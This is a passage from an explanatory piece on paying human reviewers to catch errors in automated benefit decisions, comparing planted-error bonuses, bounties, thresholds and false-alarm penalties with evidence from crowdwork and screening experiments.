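Suppose the office plants errors in 5% of Paul's claims and he is risk-neutral, so that u(b) = b. The office has to set b at 0.5/0.05, or $10, to get an effort of 0.5. Paul would see 50 planted errors a week and catch about 25, earning $250, or 25 cents a claim. That is about a hundredth of the cost of paying for correct decisions. The office would also have to pay for writing the errors and for the time Paul spent on them.

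The 25 cents is still twice the 12.5 cents that the effort costs him. The office can't see his effort, so it can't pay him exactly what the effort costs and has to set a reward large enough to make the last bit worthwhile. But the price no longer depends on the software's reliability. Full attention would cost $1 a claim whether the software erred 2% or 10% of the time, so the office has no reason to prefer worse software.

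For a risk-neutral reviewer, only the product of the planting rate and the bonus matters, so the office could equally plant errors in 2% of claims and pay $25 for each catch. This changes if the value of a bonus to the reviewer grows more slowly than its size. Suppose the utility of a bonus is its square root. At a planting rate of 5%, the bonus would have to be $100, and the expected cost would be $2.50 a claim. At 10%, a bonus of $25 would be enough, and the expected cost would fall to $1.25. More frequent tests with smaller bonuses would then cost less, at least until the cost of writing the tests exceeds the saving.

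### Paying for natural errors

Instead of planting errors, the office could pay Paul a bounty for each natural error he catches, once a colleague has verified it. He catches an error on a given claim with probability p q(e). With p at 2%, a bounty of $25 gives him the same incentive as $25 for each correct decision, because spotting an error earns him an extra $25 either way. But he would collect the bounty on only 1% of claims, so the expected cost is 25 cents a claim, the same as with planted errors.

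This comparison shows that attention is so expensive because the employer pays for correct output, and not just because errors are rare. Paying for correct output means paying the reviewer every time the software was already right. Yin and colleagues' theorems don't cover bounties, because a bounty depends on both whether the software was initially wrong and whether the final decision was right.

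The table shows what it would cost to get an effort of 0.5 from Paul under each rule. Each cell gives the size of one payment, with the expected cost per claim in brackets.

| What the office pays for | Software errs 10% of the time | Software errs 2% | Software errs 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct final decision | $5 ($4.75) | $25 ($24.75) | $500 ($499.75) |
| Each verified natural error caught | $5 ($0.25) | $25 ($0.25) | $500 ($0.25) |
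| Each planted error caught, at a planting rate of 5% | $10 ($0.25) | $10 ($0.25) | $10 ($0.25) |

A bounty rewards reviewers for finding the errors that harm claimants, and it doesn't depend on test errors resembling real ones. However, someone has to verify every override for which a reviewer claims a bounty. For a reviewer like Marta, that would mean 61 rechecks a week to confirm 12 catches. If a colleague already rechecks each override before it takes effect, verification adds no cost. If not, the rechecks could easily cost more than the bounties.

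The payments also become rare and large as the software improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, Paul would see about one natural error a week and catch one every two weeks, for $500 each time. A reviewer who went a month without a payment might conclude that the errors had stopped, or that the office was refusing to recognise them. The office, in turn, couldn't tell from an empty record whether the reviewer had read carelessly or the software had made few errors. If it planted errors, it would know how many of those there were to find.

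Large, rare payments also bring back the original problem if the reviewer dislikes risk. With the square-root utility, a bounty would have to be $625 at an error rate of 2%, for an expected cost of $6.25 a claim. At 0.1%, it would have to be $250,000, for an expected cost of $125 a claim. These figures exaggerate the effect, since Paul would probably judge his earnings by the month rather than by the claim. But planting still has an advantage over a bounty as software improves, because the employer can keep the tests frequent and the bonuses small.

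None of these rules makes natural errors cheaper to find as the software gets more reliable. At 25 cents a claim and an effort of 0.5, the office spends $25 on bonuses for each natural error caught when the software errs 2% of the time, and $500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Even if the office could observe Paul's effort and pay him only enough to compensate for it, it would spend $12.50 and $250. Planting errors limits how much the office must pay for a given level of attention, but the same attention catches fewer natural errors as they become rarer. Whether that attention is still worth paying for depends on how much harm each error does.

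An employer who could observe checking could also reward it directly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can hand a task to an AI and decide how thoroughly to verify the result. In the model, a reward that rises with the amount of verification leads more kinds of workers to verify and reduces the range of cases in which using the AI lowers quality. The size of the benefit varies with the workers' abilities. At the benefits office, though, such a reward would have to depend on something like time spent in a file, and Paul can leave a file open without checking it.

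### What the model leaves out

Yin and colleagues assume that the cost of effort rises smoothly from zero. In practice, a reviewer may have to open a claim, find the payslip and load a slow scan before seeing anything useful. Under all three pay rules in the table, an effort of 0.5 gains Paul 25 cents a claim and costs him the equivalent of 12.5 cents. If opening the file also cost him more than the remaining 12.5 cents, he would do better to accept everything unread. A modest bonus might therefore have no effect, and a somewhat larger one might have a big effect.

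In the model, the reviewer also knows the rules exactly, including how often the software errs and how often the employer plants errors. In a real office, reviewers would have to trust the employer's stated planting rate or guess it from experience. If Paul thought that the office planted errors in 1% of his claims when the true figure was 5%, he would put in an effort of only 0.1 for a $10 bonus. The office would do well to announce the rate and show him his results regularly.

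He puts the same effort into every claim because he can't tell in advance which ones are tests. For this to work, the planted errors have to look natural. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real software mistakes that people later corrected. The benefits office could collect these from successful appeals, although few of them would be overpayments.

The model leaves out false alarms, and this matters for the bonus too. If reviewers can only accept or override, someone who overrode every claim would collect every planted-error bonus without reading anything, so the employer needs some penalty for false alarms.

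Yin and colleagues supported their theory with computer simulations and did not pay any reviewers. They applied the scheme to buying human labels for data on a fixed budget, where each planted error encourages effort but replaces an item that could have provided information. With a base payment of 25 cents an item and a fixed bonus of $10, the best planting rate under their formula is about 4.8%, if planting costs almost nothing. An employer who wanted to protect claimants rather than estimate an average would have to weigh this trade-off differently.

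The simulations used real data from an American post-election survey and from research on proteins, with simulated reviewers correcting an AI's predictions. The scheme needed about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data to reach the same statistical precision as the methods it was compared with. It also did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the effort the employer expected.

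These savings show how the scheme performs if people respond to bonuses roughly as the formula predicts. The simulation didn't test whether they respond this way, because the program set each simulated reviewer's effort using that formula or a weakened version of it.

### When passable work gets easier

Software can also raise the price of attention by making careless work easier. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) compares two ways of doing a job. Careful work always produces a good result, while passable work produces one only some of the time. The employer sees the result but not the effort, and can't pay less than zero. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the payment for a good result must be at least the extra effort cost of careful work divided by the chance that passable work fails.

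Suppose careful work takes an employee 3 units of effort, passable work takes 2, and passable work fails 20% of the time. To make the extra unit of effort worthwhile, the employer must pay at least 1/0.2, or 5, for a good result. An AI tool then reduces the effort to 2.5 for careful work and 1 for passable work. The difference between them grows from 1 to 1.5, so the minimum payment rises from 5 to 7.5.

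If a good result is worth 22 to the employer and the employee has no better offer elsewhere, careful work earns the employer a profit of 17 before the tool arrives, compared with 15.6 for passable work. Once the tool has made the work easier, careful work earns the employer 14.5 and passable work 16.6. The employer therefore gives up on careful work and pays just enough to cover the employee's effort. Its profit falls from 17 to 16.6, and the employee, who used to earn 2 more than was needed to cover their effort, now earns nothing extra.

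This mechanism would add to the one in Yin and colleagues' model. Paul can accept a decision with one click, but the software may do little to help him read a badly scanned medical report, so checking a claim can take much more effort than accepting it. If he accepts a claim unread, the chance of a wrong decision is only 2%, and it falls as the software improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) analyse how this kind of falling risk affects the pay of people who manage investments. When AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, the employer has to pay the worker more to prevent shirking.

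Fahn and colleagues expect some employers to respond by redesigning jobs, replacing roles that involve judgement, verification and responsibility for quality with narrower ones in which satisfactory work is enough. By the same reasoning, an office that had to keep a human reviewer might stop paying for careful reading and require only a signature. Their argument is also theoretical, and it depends on AI saving more effort on passable work than on careful work. The studies they cite in support mostly concern writing and customer service, where AI helped the weaker workers most, rather than the checking of automated decisions.

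## Setting the bonus threshold

Suppose the benefits office plants ten errors a month in each reviewer's queue and pays $100 to anyone who catches at least eight. The rule is easy to explain and costs at most $100 a month per reviewer. But with only ten tests, many of the awards depend on luck. The office also needs a limit on false alarms.

### Luck and the number of tests

Let q be a reviewer's true detection rate on planted errors. If the errors are equally hard to spot, the chance of catching at least k out of n is

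P(q) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j errors out of n. With a threshold of eight out of ten, a reviewer who truly catches 70% of planted errors gets the bonus about 38% of the time, and one who catches 90% gets it about 93% of the time. Over a year, the weaker reviewer would collect the bonus in four or five months, and the stronger one would miss it about once.

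Planting more errors makes the result fairer. If the office plants 50 errors and sets the threshold at 40, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors passes about 8% of the time, and one who catches 90% passes about 99% of the time. Planting 100 errors and setting the threshold at 80 reduces the weaker reviewer's chance only to about 2%. Ranking airport screeners reliably took several hundred planted items each, but telling a 70% reviewer from a 90% one takes far fewer.

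Each extra planted error takes time that could have gone to a real claim. At 1,000 claims in a 40-hour week, Marta spends 2.4 minutes on each, so 50 planted errors take two hours of her month and ten take 24 minutes. A weekly bonus based on 50 planted errors would take two hours every week, which makes it hard to combine a short bonus period with a fair result.

### Which wrong awards do more harm

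With a higher threshold, fewer careless reviewers earn the bonus, but more careful ones miss it. The table shows this trade-off for ten planted errors, assuming careful reviewers catch 90% of them and careless reviewers catch 70%.

| Catches needed | Careful reviewer goes unpaid | Careless reviewer gets paid | Gain in the chance of a bonus from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 65% | 34 points |
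| 8 | 7% | 38% | 55 points |
| 9 | 26% | 15% | 59 points |
| 10 | 65% | 3% | 32 points |

In a simple economic model, only the last column matters. A reviewer decides whether the higher chance of a bonus is worth the extra effort, and both kinds of mistake reduce that gain equally. By this standard, a threshold of nine out of ten is slightly better than eight.

Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2011), in *How Unjust! An Experimental Investigation of Supervisors’ Evaluation Errors and Agents’ Incentives*, tested whether people treat the two mistakes alike. In their experiment, 84 people in Rome, mostly students, counted the 1s in tables of 50 digits for ten minutes, earning 3 cents for each correct table. Each participant then chose whether to leave or work another 40 minutes towards a target set at 90% of their earlier pace.

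The reward was €6.60. Participants made a choice under each of three rules, and the experimenters then applied one of them. Under the first, everyone who met the target got the reward and nobody else did. Under the second, people who met the target had an 80% chance of getting nothing. Under the third, people who met the target always got the reward, but those who missed it also had an 80% chance of getting it. Working raised expected pay by €1.32 under both faulty rules.

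When rewards were assigned without mistakes, 82.5% of people chose to work. The share was 62.5% when people who hadn't earned the reward often received it, and 32.5% when people who had earned it often didn't. In sessions where everyone also got a fixed €5.28, the corresponding shares were 90.9%, 70.5% and 54.5%. Denying deserved rewards therefore discouraged more people than paying undeserved ones, although the difference was smaller when people had some guaranteed pay.

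Marchegiani and colleagues suggest that people resent losing a reward they have earned more than they mind an undeserved one. They doubt that risk aversion explains the result, because under their assumptions it would affect both choices equally, and a separate lottery test did not predict who chose to work. However, work guaranteed the reward under one faulty rule and gave only a chance of it under the other. Many people value certainty for its own sake, which could also explain the result. An 80% failure rate is also far higher than most employers would tolerate.

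If reviewers react in the same way, the office should set the threshold at eight out of ten rather than nine. It would give up four points in the last column, but a careful reviewer would miss the bonus 7% of the time instead of 26%.

### Where a threshold motivates

A reviewer's gain from a small improvement depends on how steeply the chance of passing rises at their present detection rate. This is the derivative of P(q):

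P′(q) = n C(n − 1, k − 1) qᵏ⁻¹ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

One more catch earns the reviewer the bonus only if the other n − 1 tests produce exactly k − 1 catches. With a threshold of eight out of ten, that means seven catches in the other nine. The formula multiplies the probability of this by n. For a bonus of $100, the derivative is also the dollar value of raising the detection rate by one percentage point.

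| True detection rate | Chance of 8 out of 10 | Value of one more point | Chance of 40 out of 50 | Value of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | $1.61 | 0.2% | $0.10 |
| 70% | 38% | $2.67 | 8% | $2.21 |
| 80% | 68% | $3.02 | 58% | $6.99 |
| 90% | 93% | $1.72 | 99% | $0.67 |
| 95% | 99% | $0.63 | over 99.9% | less than $0.01 |

Under either rule, reviewers who catch close to 80% of errors gain the most from improving. Under the ten-error rule, a small improvement earns Marta, who catches 60%, about half as much as it earns a reviewer at 80%. Someone who caught 40% would gain only 21 cents per percentage point.

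The longer test is fairer, but it concentrates the incentive on people near the threshold. Marta's gain from one extra point falls from $1.61 to 10 cents, because she can no longer pass on the strength of a lucky month. Improving from 60% to 80% would still raise her expected bonus by about $58, compared with $51 under the shorter test, but she will try only if she believes she can improve that much. The office could give her a nearer goal by splitting the bonus into $50 for catching 60% of the planted errors and another $50 for catching 80%.

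### When the result is settled early

The incentive also changes during the month. Suppose Marta has improved and now catches 80% of planted errors, and the office reports each test result as it happens. At the start of the month, catching the next planted error raises her expected bonus by about $30. After three catches and two misses, she needs all five remaining errors, and catching the next one raises it by $41. If she misses that one, she can no longer earn the bonus, so catching the other four gains her nothing.

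A good start can also weaken the incentive. Suppose a reviewer gets a $100 bonus for catching at least eight of ten test claims, and has an 80% chance of catching each one. If she catches the first seven, catching the next raises her expected bonus by only $4. After the eighth catch, she can't lose the bonus. The incentive is strongest when she reaches the last test with seven catches and two misses, because the whole $100 then depends on one claim.

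Weaker reviewers are more likely to lose the incentive early. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% has a 32% chance of missing at least three of the first five errors, which would put the bonus out of reach with half the month left. The chance is 6% for a reviewer with a detection rate of 80%.

Sales quotas create a similar problem. Salespeople bring deals forward or hold them back to suit their pay, a pattern studied by economists including Paul Oyer (1998). *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examined a large software vendor whose commission rate rose as sales accumulated. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal was worth more to them, and the resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

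Marta can read carefully while her bonus is in doubt and skim once it is settled. If the office allows it, she could also leave difficult claims until the next month. She can't choose to review the claims with planted errors sooner, because she doesn't know which ones they are.

Paying the bonus in advance could make gaming worse. *The Negative Consequences of Loss Framed Performance Incentives* describes a car manufacturer that paid its dealers a large bonus for exceeding each of two monthly sales targets. The company thought dealers might try harder if it paid them beforehand, because missing a target would then feel like a loss. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, such a scheme also encourages more gaming.

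Using separate planted errors for feedback and for the bonus would help, because Marta would not know her bonus results until the end of the month. The office could also base each month's bonus on the last 50 tests, whenever they took place. Each catch would then count towards several bonuses, so Marta would still have a reason to look for errors after a bad week.

### Paying people to find typos

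Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested threshold bonuses on Mechanical Turk workers in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. In the main experiment, 1,000 people proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 planted typos. They had to give each typo's line number, the misspelled word and the correction. The base pay was 50 cents.

One group of workers got no bonus, a second got an extra $1 however many typos they found, and a third got $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found. With so many workers, somebody would probably find each typo, so the threshold was in effect 15 of the 20 typos.

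The threshold bonus and the unconditional dollar each led workers to find 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. Both differences were statistically significant, though not by much. Total pay averaged 97 cents a worker with the threshold bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional dollar, so each additional typo found cost about 36 cents in extra pay with the threshold bonus and 77 cents with the dollar.

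Fear of having their work rejected may explain why people worked harder for money they would get anyway. An employer on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the base pay and gets a lower approval rating. To test whether this fear mattered, Ho and colleagues promised half of the workers in each group their base pay if they found a single typo, and put one in the first few lines. With this promise, workers found 1.5 fewer typos when there was no bonus and 1.3 fewer when everyone got the extra dollar. The promise made no significant difference to workers with the threshold bonus.

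*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) likewise notes that the threat of rejection on Prolific, a similar platform, gives workers on a fixed wage a reason to meet a minimum standard. A salaried reviewer doesn't risk losing a day's pay over a missed error, so a pay rise at the benefits office might have less effect than the unconditional dollar did online.

Because the workers had learned about the extra money only after accepting the job, another experiment tested whether they had been repaying an unexpected kindness. In it, 800 people were invited to compare 20 pairs of pictures, half of them identical, and say whether each pair matched. One group was offered 50 cents, another was offered $1.50, and a third was offered 50 cents and later given a surprise dollar. The fourth was offered 50 cents plus $1 for getting at least 80% of the pairs right.

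The surprise payment worked no better than the same amount announced in advance. Both improved on the 50-cent wage, but the threshold bonus beat all three. This task is closer to reviewing than proofreading is, because workers had to judge every item and lost credit for false alarms as well as misses. However, half the pairs contained a difference, while only 2% of the software's decisions at the benefits office are wrong.

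### How high the line, and how large the bonus

In a follow-up with the proofreading task, Ho and colleagues kept the $1 bonus but varied the threshold for earning it. A 75% threshold again raised the number of typos found, by 1.2 over the group with no bonus. A 25% threshold raised it by 1.1, but that result was not quite significant. At 100%, workers did not do significantly better than those with no bonus, perhaps because some thought the target was impossible and gave up.

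The wording of the threshold mattered more than whether it was 25% or 75%. Finding 25% of the 20 typos means finding five, but workers told to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer on average than workers told to find 25% of the typos others had found. The "at least 5" group didn't stop reading any earlier. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers with the percentage target may have thought they needed more than five, because they didn't know how many typos there were.

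Their model of worker behaviour accounts for this by using the chances of payment as the worker sees them. With base pay w and bonus B, the worker chooses the quality of work q that gives the highest value of

w × Pr(base | q) + B × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where c(q) is the cost of producing that quality and each Pr is what the worker believes the chance to be. At the benefits office, the pass probabilities in the earlier tables would motivate Marta only if she had a rough idea of them. If she greatly overestimated her detection rate, she might see no reason to improve.

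Ho and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus for reaching 75%. A bonus of 5 cents on the 50-cent base had no visible effect. Across all the amounts tested, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found, though the gain was smaller when the bonus was already large. They argue that this explains some disappointing results in earlier studies. Shaw, Horton and Chen had offered only 3 cents on a base of 30. Yin, Chen and Sun had compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent. Even the smallest of these may have been enough to get people's full effort, and the study had no group without a bonus for comparison.

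Kaynar and Siddiq (2022), in *Estimating Effects of Incentive Contracts in Online Labor Platforms*, looked more closely at where the benefit stops. They planted ten typos in a 500-word newspaper extract and offered one payment for finding at least 25% of them and a further bonus for 75%. They set both amounts at random for each worker, between 10 cents and $1. They received 346 submissions from the United States and India, many of which scored zero, and used them to estimate how workers would respond to other combinations.

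When the base payment was 10 cents, raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the estimated chance of reaching 75% from 21% to 36% in the American group and from 9% to 17% in the Indian group. When the base payment was $1, the same increase in the bonus raised the chance only from 34% to 37% in the American group and from 18% to 22% in the Indian group. With the best combination of base payment and bonus for each budget, the benefits levelled off at an expected payment of about 30 cents in the United States and 60 cents in India.

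These figures come from a fitted model, so the researchers tried six of its recommended contracts on new workers. Among American submissions, 5 of 20 reached the bonus level at a budget of 25 cents a worker, 17 of 52 at 50 cents and 14 of 39 at 75 cents. The Indian results at the same budgets were 9 of 73, 10 of 79 and 8 of 71, so tripling the budget made no visible difference. All six results fell within the model's predicted ranges, but those ranges were wide.

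Most workers in both countries failed to reach the 75% threshold at any bonus offered. Many may have been too far below it for a larger bonus to help, as the derivative would suggest. Kaynar and Siddiq can't confirm this, because in their main model all workers in a country are alike. But an employer whose reviewers mostly miss the threshold would do well to examine the threshold and the work itself before doubling the bonus.

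### Tasks where a bonus did not help

Ho and colleagues found two tasks in which a $1 bonus made no significant difference. In one, 220 people transcribed handwriting, and the bonus was for getting 90% of the words right in one of two images. People without a bonus already averaged 95.2% accuracy, so they had little room to improve. On the harder image, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance.

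The second task, in which 400 people transcribed ten short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, left plenty of room for improvement. Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. Bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% all failed to raise accuracy, probably because motivation doesn't help much when a listener can't make out a word.

The researchers then compared how long people spent on each task with how well they did. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly. In the two transcription tasks, time and quality were not significantly related. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a small trial at a fixed wage first, and considering a bonus only if people who spend longer do better work.

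The trial is cheap to run, but it can mislead because slower workers may also be more skilled or more conscientious. The benefits office could get a clearer answer by having the same reviewers check some claims at their usual pace and similar claims with twice as long. With more time, they might catch many more claims that used the wrong income year, but no more that misread a medical report. A threshold that counted both kinds of error together would then partly reward reviewers for the medical knowledge they already have.

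### Other ways to pay for catches

Four schemes that each pay at most $100 for ten planted errors would pay very different amounts for the same month's work. The ranking scheme gives $100 to the reviewer with the most catches. The table assumes that the best colleague has caught eight. The "double or nothing" scheme lets reviewers refer a claim they are unsure about to a colleague.

| Errors caught | Threshold of eight | $10 per catch | Prize for the top score | Double or nothing, rest referred | Double or nothing, rest missed |
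|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $50 | $0 | $3.13 | $0 |
| 7 | $0 | $70 | $0 | $12.50 | $0 |
| 8 | $100 | $80 | $50 (shared) | $25 | $0 |
| 9 | $100 | $90 | $100 | $50 | $0 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Linear pay of $10 per catch avoids the jump in pay between seven and eight catches. An extra percentage point of detection is worth $1 to every reviewer, every catch earns money until the last day of the month, and a miss costs only $10. But the office also pays for catches that reviewers would have made anyway. To give a reviewer with an 80% detection rate the same incentive as the threshold, the office would have to pay about $30 per catch. That reviewer would then earn about $240 a month, compared with an expected $68 under the threshold.

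Ranking reviewers against each other protects them if the office accidentally plants unusually hard errors, because everyone's score falls together. How much it motivates them depends on how close the competition is. If Marta knows that a colleague is far ahead of her, she has no more reason to try than if she were far below a fixed threshold. A good reviewer can also lose every month to one who is slightly better or luckier.

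Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed the last scheme for online workers who answer questions and can skip any they are unsure of. The employer mixes G gold questions into the job and pays

(M − m) Tᴳ × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_G + m

where M is the maximum payment and m the minimum. The score s for each gold question is 1/T if the answer is right, 1 if the worker skipped it and 0 if the answer is wrong. T is the level of confidence above which the employer wants workers to answer. With three gold questions, a T of 50% and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, but one wrong answer reduces it to nothing.

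This gives workers a reason to be honest about their doubts. A worker who is right with probability p multiplies their expected reward by p/T if they answer and by 1 if they skip, so answering pays only when p is greater than T. Shah and Zhou prove that no other scheme encourages this behaviour while paying the minimum to everyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. Their scheme also pays little for guessing. With two possible answers to each of the three questions, a worker who guessed at random would earn 10 cents on average. If the employer instead added up separate rewards for each question, with the same 80-cent maximum, that worker would earn 40 cents on average.

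Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, with 35 workers for each payment rule in each task. Workers who could skip questions got a much smaller share of their attempted questions wrong than workers paid a fixed amount per right answer, for a similar total cost. In most cases, their answers were also more accurate after the researchers combined several workers' votes. But the comparison group couldn't skip questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the option to skip. They describe the results as preliminary.

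The benefits office would have to include correct decisions among the tests to penalise false alarms. The greater difficulty is that Marta may feel sure when she misses an error. If she doesn't notice that a payslip is from the wrong year, she will confidently accept the claim and lose the whole bonus. A reviewer who never referred a claim would in effect need ten out of ten, and even one who caught 90% of planted errors would earn the bonus only about 35% of the time.

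## Rewarding catches and the rise in false alarms

A bonus for catches, with no penalty for false alarms, gives reviewers a reason to override any claim that looks slightly odd. Few reviewers would override every claim, if only because a manager would notice. Signal detection theory can show how strongly the bonus affects their decisions on the slightly odd ones.

### The best criterion for given payoffs

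Suppose Marta has read a file and has to decide whether to override. If the software was wrong, overriding earns her the value of a catch and spares her the cost of a miss. If it was right, overriding costs her a false alarm and the value of a correct acceptance. She should override when her expected gain is larger than her expected loss. Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning*, give the standard rule for where to draw the line:

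β = [(1 − p) / p] × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence, so the first bracket is the odds that a decision is correct. Marta should override if the evidence in the file is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one. For example, a missing payslip that turns up in 30% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones is 30 times as likely to appear with a wrong decision.

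When all four stakes are equal, β is 49 at a prevalence of 2%, and Marta should accept the automated decision on the claim with the missing payslip. At a prevalence of 5%, β is 19 and she should override the decision. If the combined stakes of a catch and a miss are ten times those of a correct acceptance and a false alarm, β falls to 4.9 and 1.9 respectively.

The best criterion c is the natural logarithm of β divided by the reviewer's sensitivity, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains. The table applies this formula to Marta, whose sensitivity is about 1.9.

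| Prevalence | Stakes in a wrong decision | β | Marta's detection rate | Her false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Same as in a right one | 49 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2% | Ten times as high | 4.9 | 54% | 4% |
| 5% | Same as in a right one | 19 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 5% | Ten times as high | 1.9 | 73% | 10% |

Marta's actual record, with 60% of errors caught and a false alarm rate of 5%, corresponds to a β of about 3.8. At a prevalence of 2%, that would be the best choice for someone who thought the stakes were 13 times as high in a wrong decision as in a right one. That weighting may well be reasonable when a wrong decision leaves a claimant without income.

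If false alarms carry no penalty and correct acceptances earn nothing, β is zero at any error rate, and even the weakest evidence justifies an override. Suppose the office plants 50 errors among Marta's 1,000 weekly claims and pays her $10 for each one she catches. She would earn $300 by reading the files and catching 60% of the errors, but $500 by overriding every claim unread. The office would then have to restore about 950 correct decisions.

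A reviewer can collect the bonus by rejecting every decision because the task only asks her to accept or reject. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders had to correct each typo they reported, so they couldn't collect the bonus by flagging every line. The benefits office could likewise pay only for overrides that include the correct payment amount, which a reviewer who hadn't opened the file would almost never guess.

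The requirement is less useful when there are only two possible answers. If the software has refused a claim, overriding the refusal means approving it, so the office would also have to ask what was wrong. Even then, a reviewer who has read the file and found a doubtful figure loses little by submitting a correction in case it is right. The main deterrent is the time it takes to write one. Marta could review two ordinary claims in the five minutes she needs to write a correction, whether the error is real or imagined, so she may let some real errors through to save time.

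### What happens when experimenters change the payoffs

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked participants to look for a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often the object appeared and what participants earned or lost for finding or missing it. Participants found the object a smaller share of the time when it appeared less often, which is the prevalence effect. Higher rewards for finding it raised the detection rate again. A model in which people maximise expected reward accurately predicted detection in every condition, and participants learned the best strategy quickly.

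Other researchers have found weaker responses to payoffs. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* reports an experiment in which a target could appear in either of two places, with different probabilities and rewards. People favoured the likelier or better-paid place, but not enough to earn the most money.

The two results may be compatible. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona argue that earlier studies underrated people because they ignored how people perceive rewards. If $10 feels less than twice as good as $5, someone can maximize their rewards as they perceive them without earning the most dollars possible. An employer who puts dollar amounts into the formula should therefore expect reviewers to move in the predicted direction, but perhaps not as far as predicted.

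In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) tested rewards in a harder search, where people had to keep three possible targets in mind. Half of the 400 displays contained one of the targets. The most common target appeared in 70% of those displays and the rarest in 10%. In one online experiment, 36 people earned 7 points for finding the rarest target and 1 point for finding the most common. In another, 36 different people earned 2 points for finding any target. Points gave people chances in a £25 lottery, and only answers given within a second counted.

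People missed the rarest target most often under both reward schemes, but the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets was smaller when finding the rare one earned a larger reward. The evidence is modest because the comparison between the two groups was exploratory. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite two earlier studies (Won and Leber; Clark and Gilchrist) that contradict the claim that rewards can make up for rarity.

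A higher detection rate alone doesn't show whether people searched better or lowered their criterion for reporting a target. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that the false alarm rate may not show this either. More caution normally lowers both rates, but if there were almost no false alarms to begin with, that rate can barely fall, and caution looks the same as poor attention.

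Madhavan and colleagues did measure both rates. They asked 75 students and residents of Pittsburgh to act as airport screeners and click on any threat they saw in an X-ray picture of a bag. On the first day, each person saw 360 bags for four seconds each, and a fifth of the bags contained a metal tool or a sharp piece of glass. On the second day, the threats were new objects of the same kinds. The table shows how many points each group gained or lost on the first day and its sensitivity on both days.

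| Group | Catch | Miss | False alarm | Correct acceptance | Sensitivity, day 1 | Sensitivity, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward for catches | +350 | −50 | −24 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Large penalty for misses | +50 | −350 | −24 | +1 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Equal points | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| No points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| No points, no preview of the threats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.67 |

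The formula adds the reward for catches to the penalty for misses, so a large reward has the same effect on the best β as a large penalty. In both groups the best β was 4 × 25/400, or 0.25, compared with 4 when the points were equal, so people should have clicked on quite weak evidence.

Both groups with large stakes caught more threats than the groups with equal points or none. But the group rewarded for catches raised more false alarms than the group penalised for misses, especially on the second day, without catching significantly more threats. Its members also spent longer searching bags that contained no threat. Madhavan and colleagues suggest that people who could lose points thought harder before clicking.

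The group rewarded for catches also had the lowest criterion on the first day, as the formula predicts. But the exact values are unreliable. The group without a preview caught 61% of the threats with a false alarm rate of 24%. The usual formula gives a criterion of about 0.2 for those rates, while the paper reports 1.24.

People rewarded for catches also had lower sensitivity, so they were not simply making the same judgements with a lower threshold. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since d' can fall when people flag more readily, even if their skill stays the same. The groups were also small, with about 15 people each. The paper gives two accounts of how participants earned the cash bonus of up to $6. In one, it depended on points. In the other, it depended on getting at least half the bags right in each block of 30, which someone who never clicked would have done. Participants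 knew only about the points.

None of this suggests that paying for catches makes reviewers better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. The screeners had only four seconds per bag, so extra effort could do little to help. A bonus might do more for someone like Paul, who has stopped opening the files.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, pays private firms a share of the improper payments they find. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) describes how these firms, known as recovery auditors, work. There are four, each covering one region. Each firm uses its own algorithm to flag suspicious hospital claims. An employee, usually a nurse or a medical coder, then asks the hospital for the patient's records and decides whether Medicare paid the wrong amount. If so, the firm sends the hospital a letter giving the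 amount and the reasons.

The firm earns between 9% and 12.5% of the money it reclaims, after any appeals. At the top rate, it would earn $1,250 for recovering the full $10,000 that Medicare paid for a hospital stay. It earns no fee for correctly deciding that a payment was proper. If it wrongly demands money back and the hospital wins on appeal, the firm loses the fee and the cost of its work, but pays no separate penalty under this arrangement.

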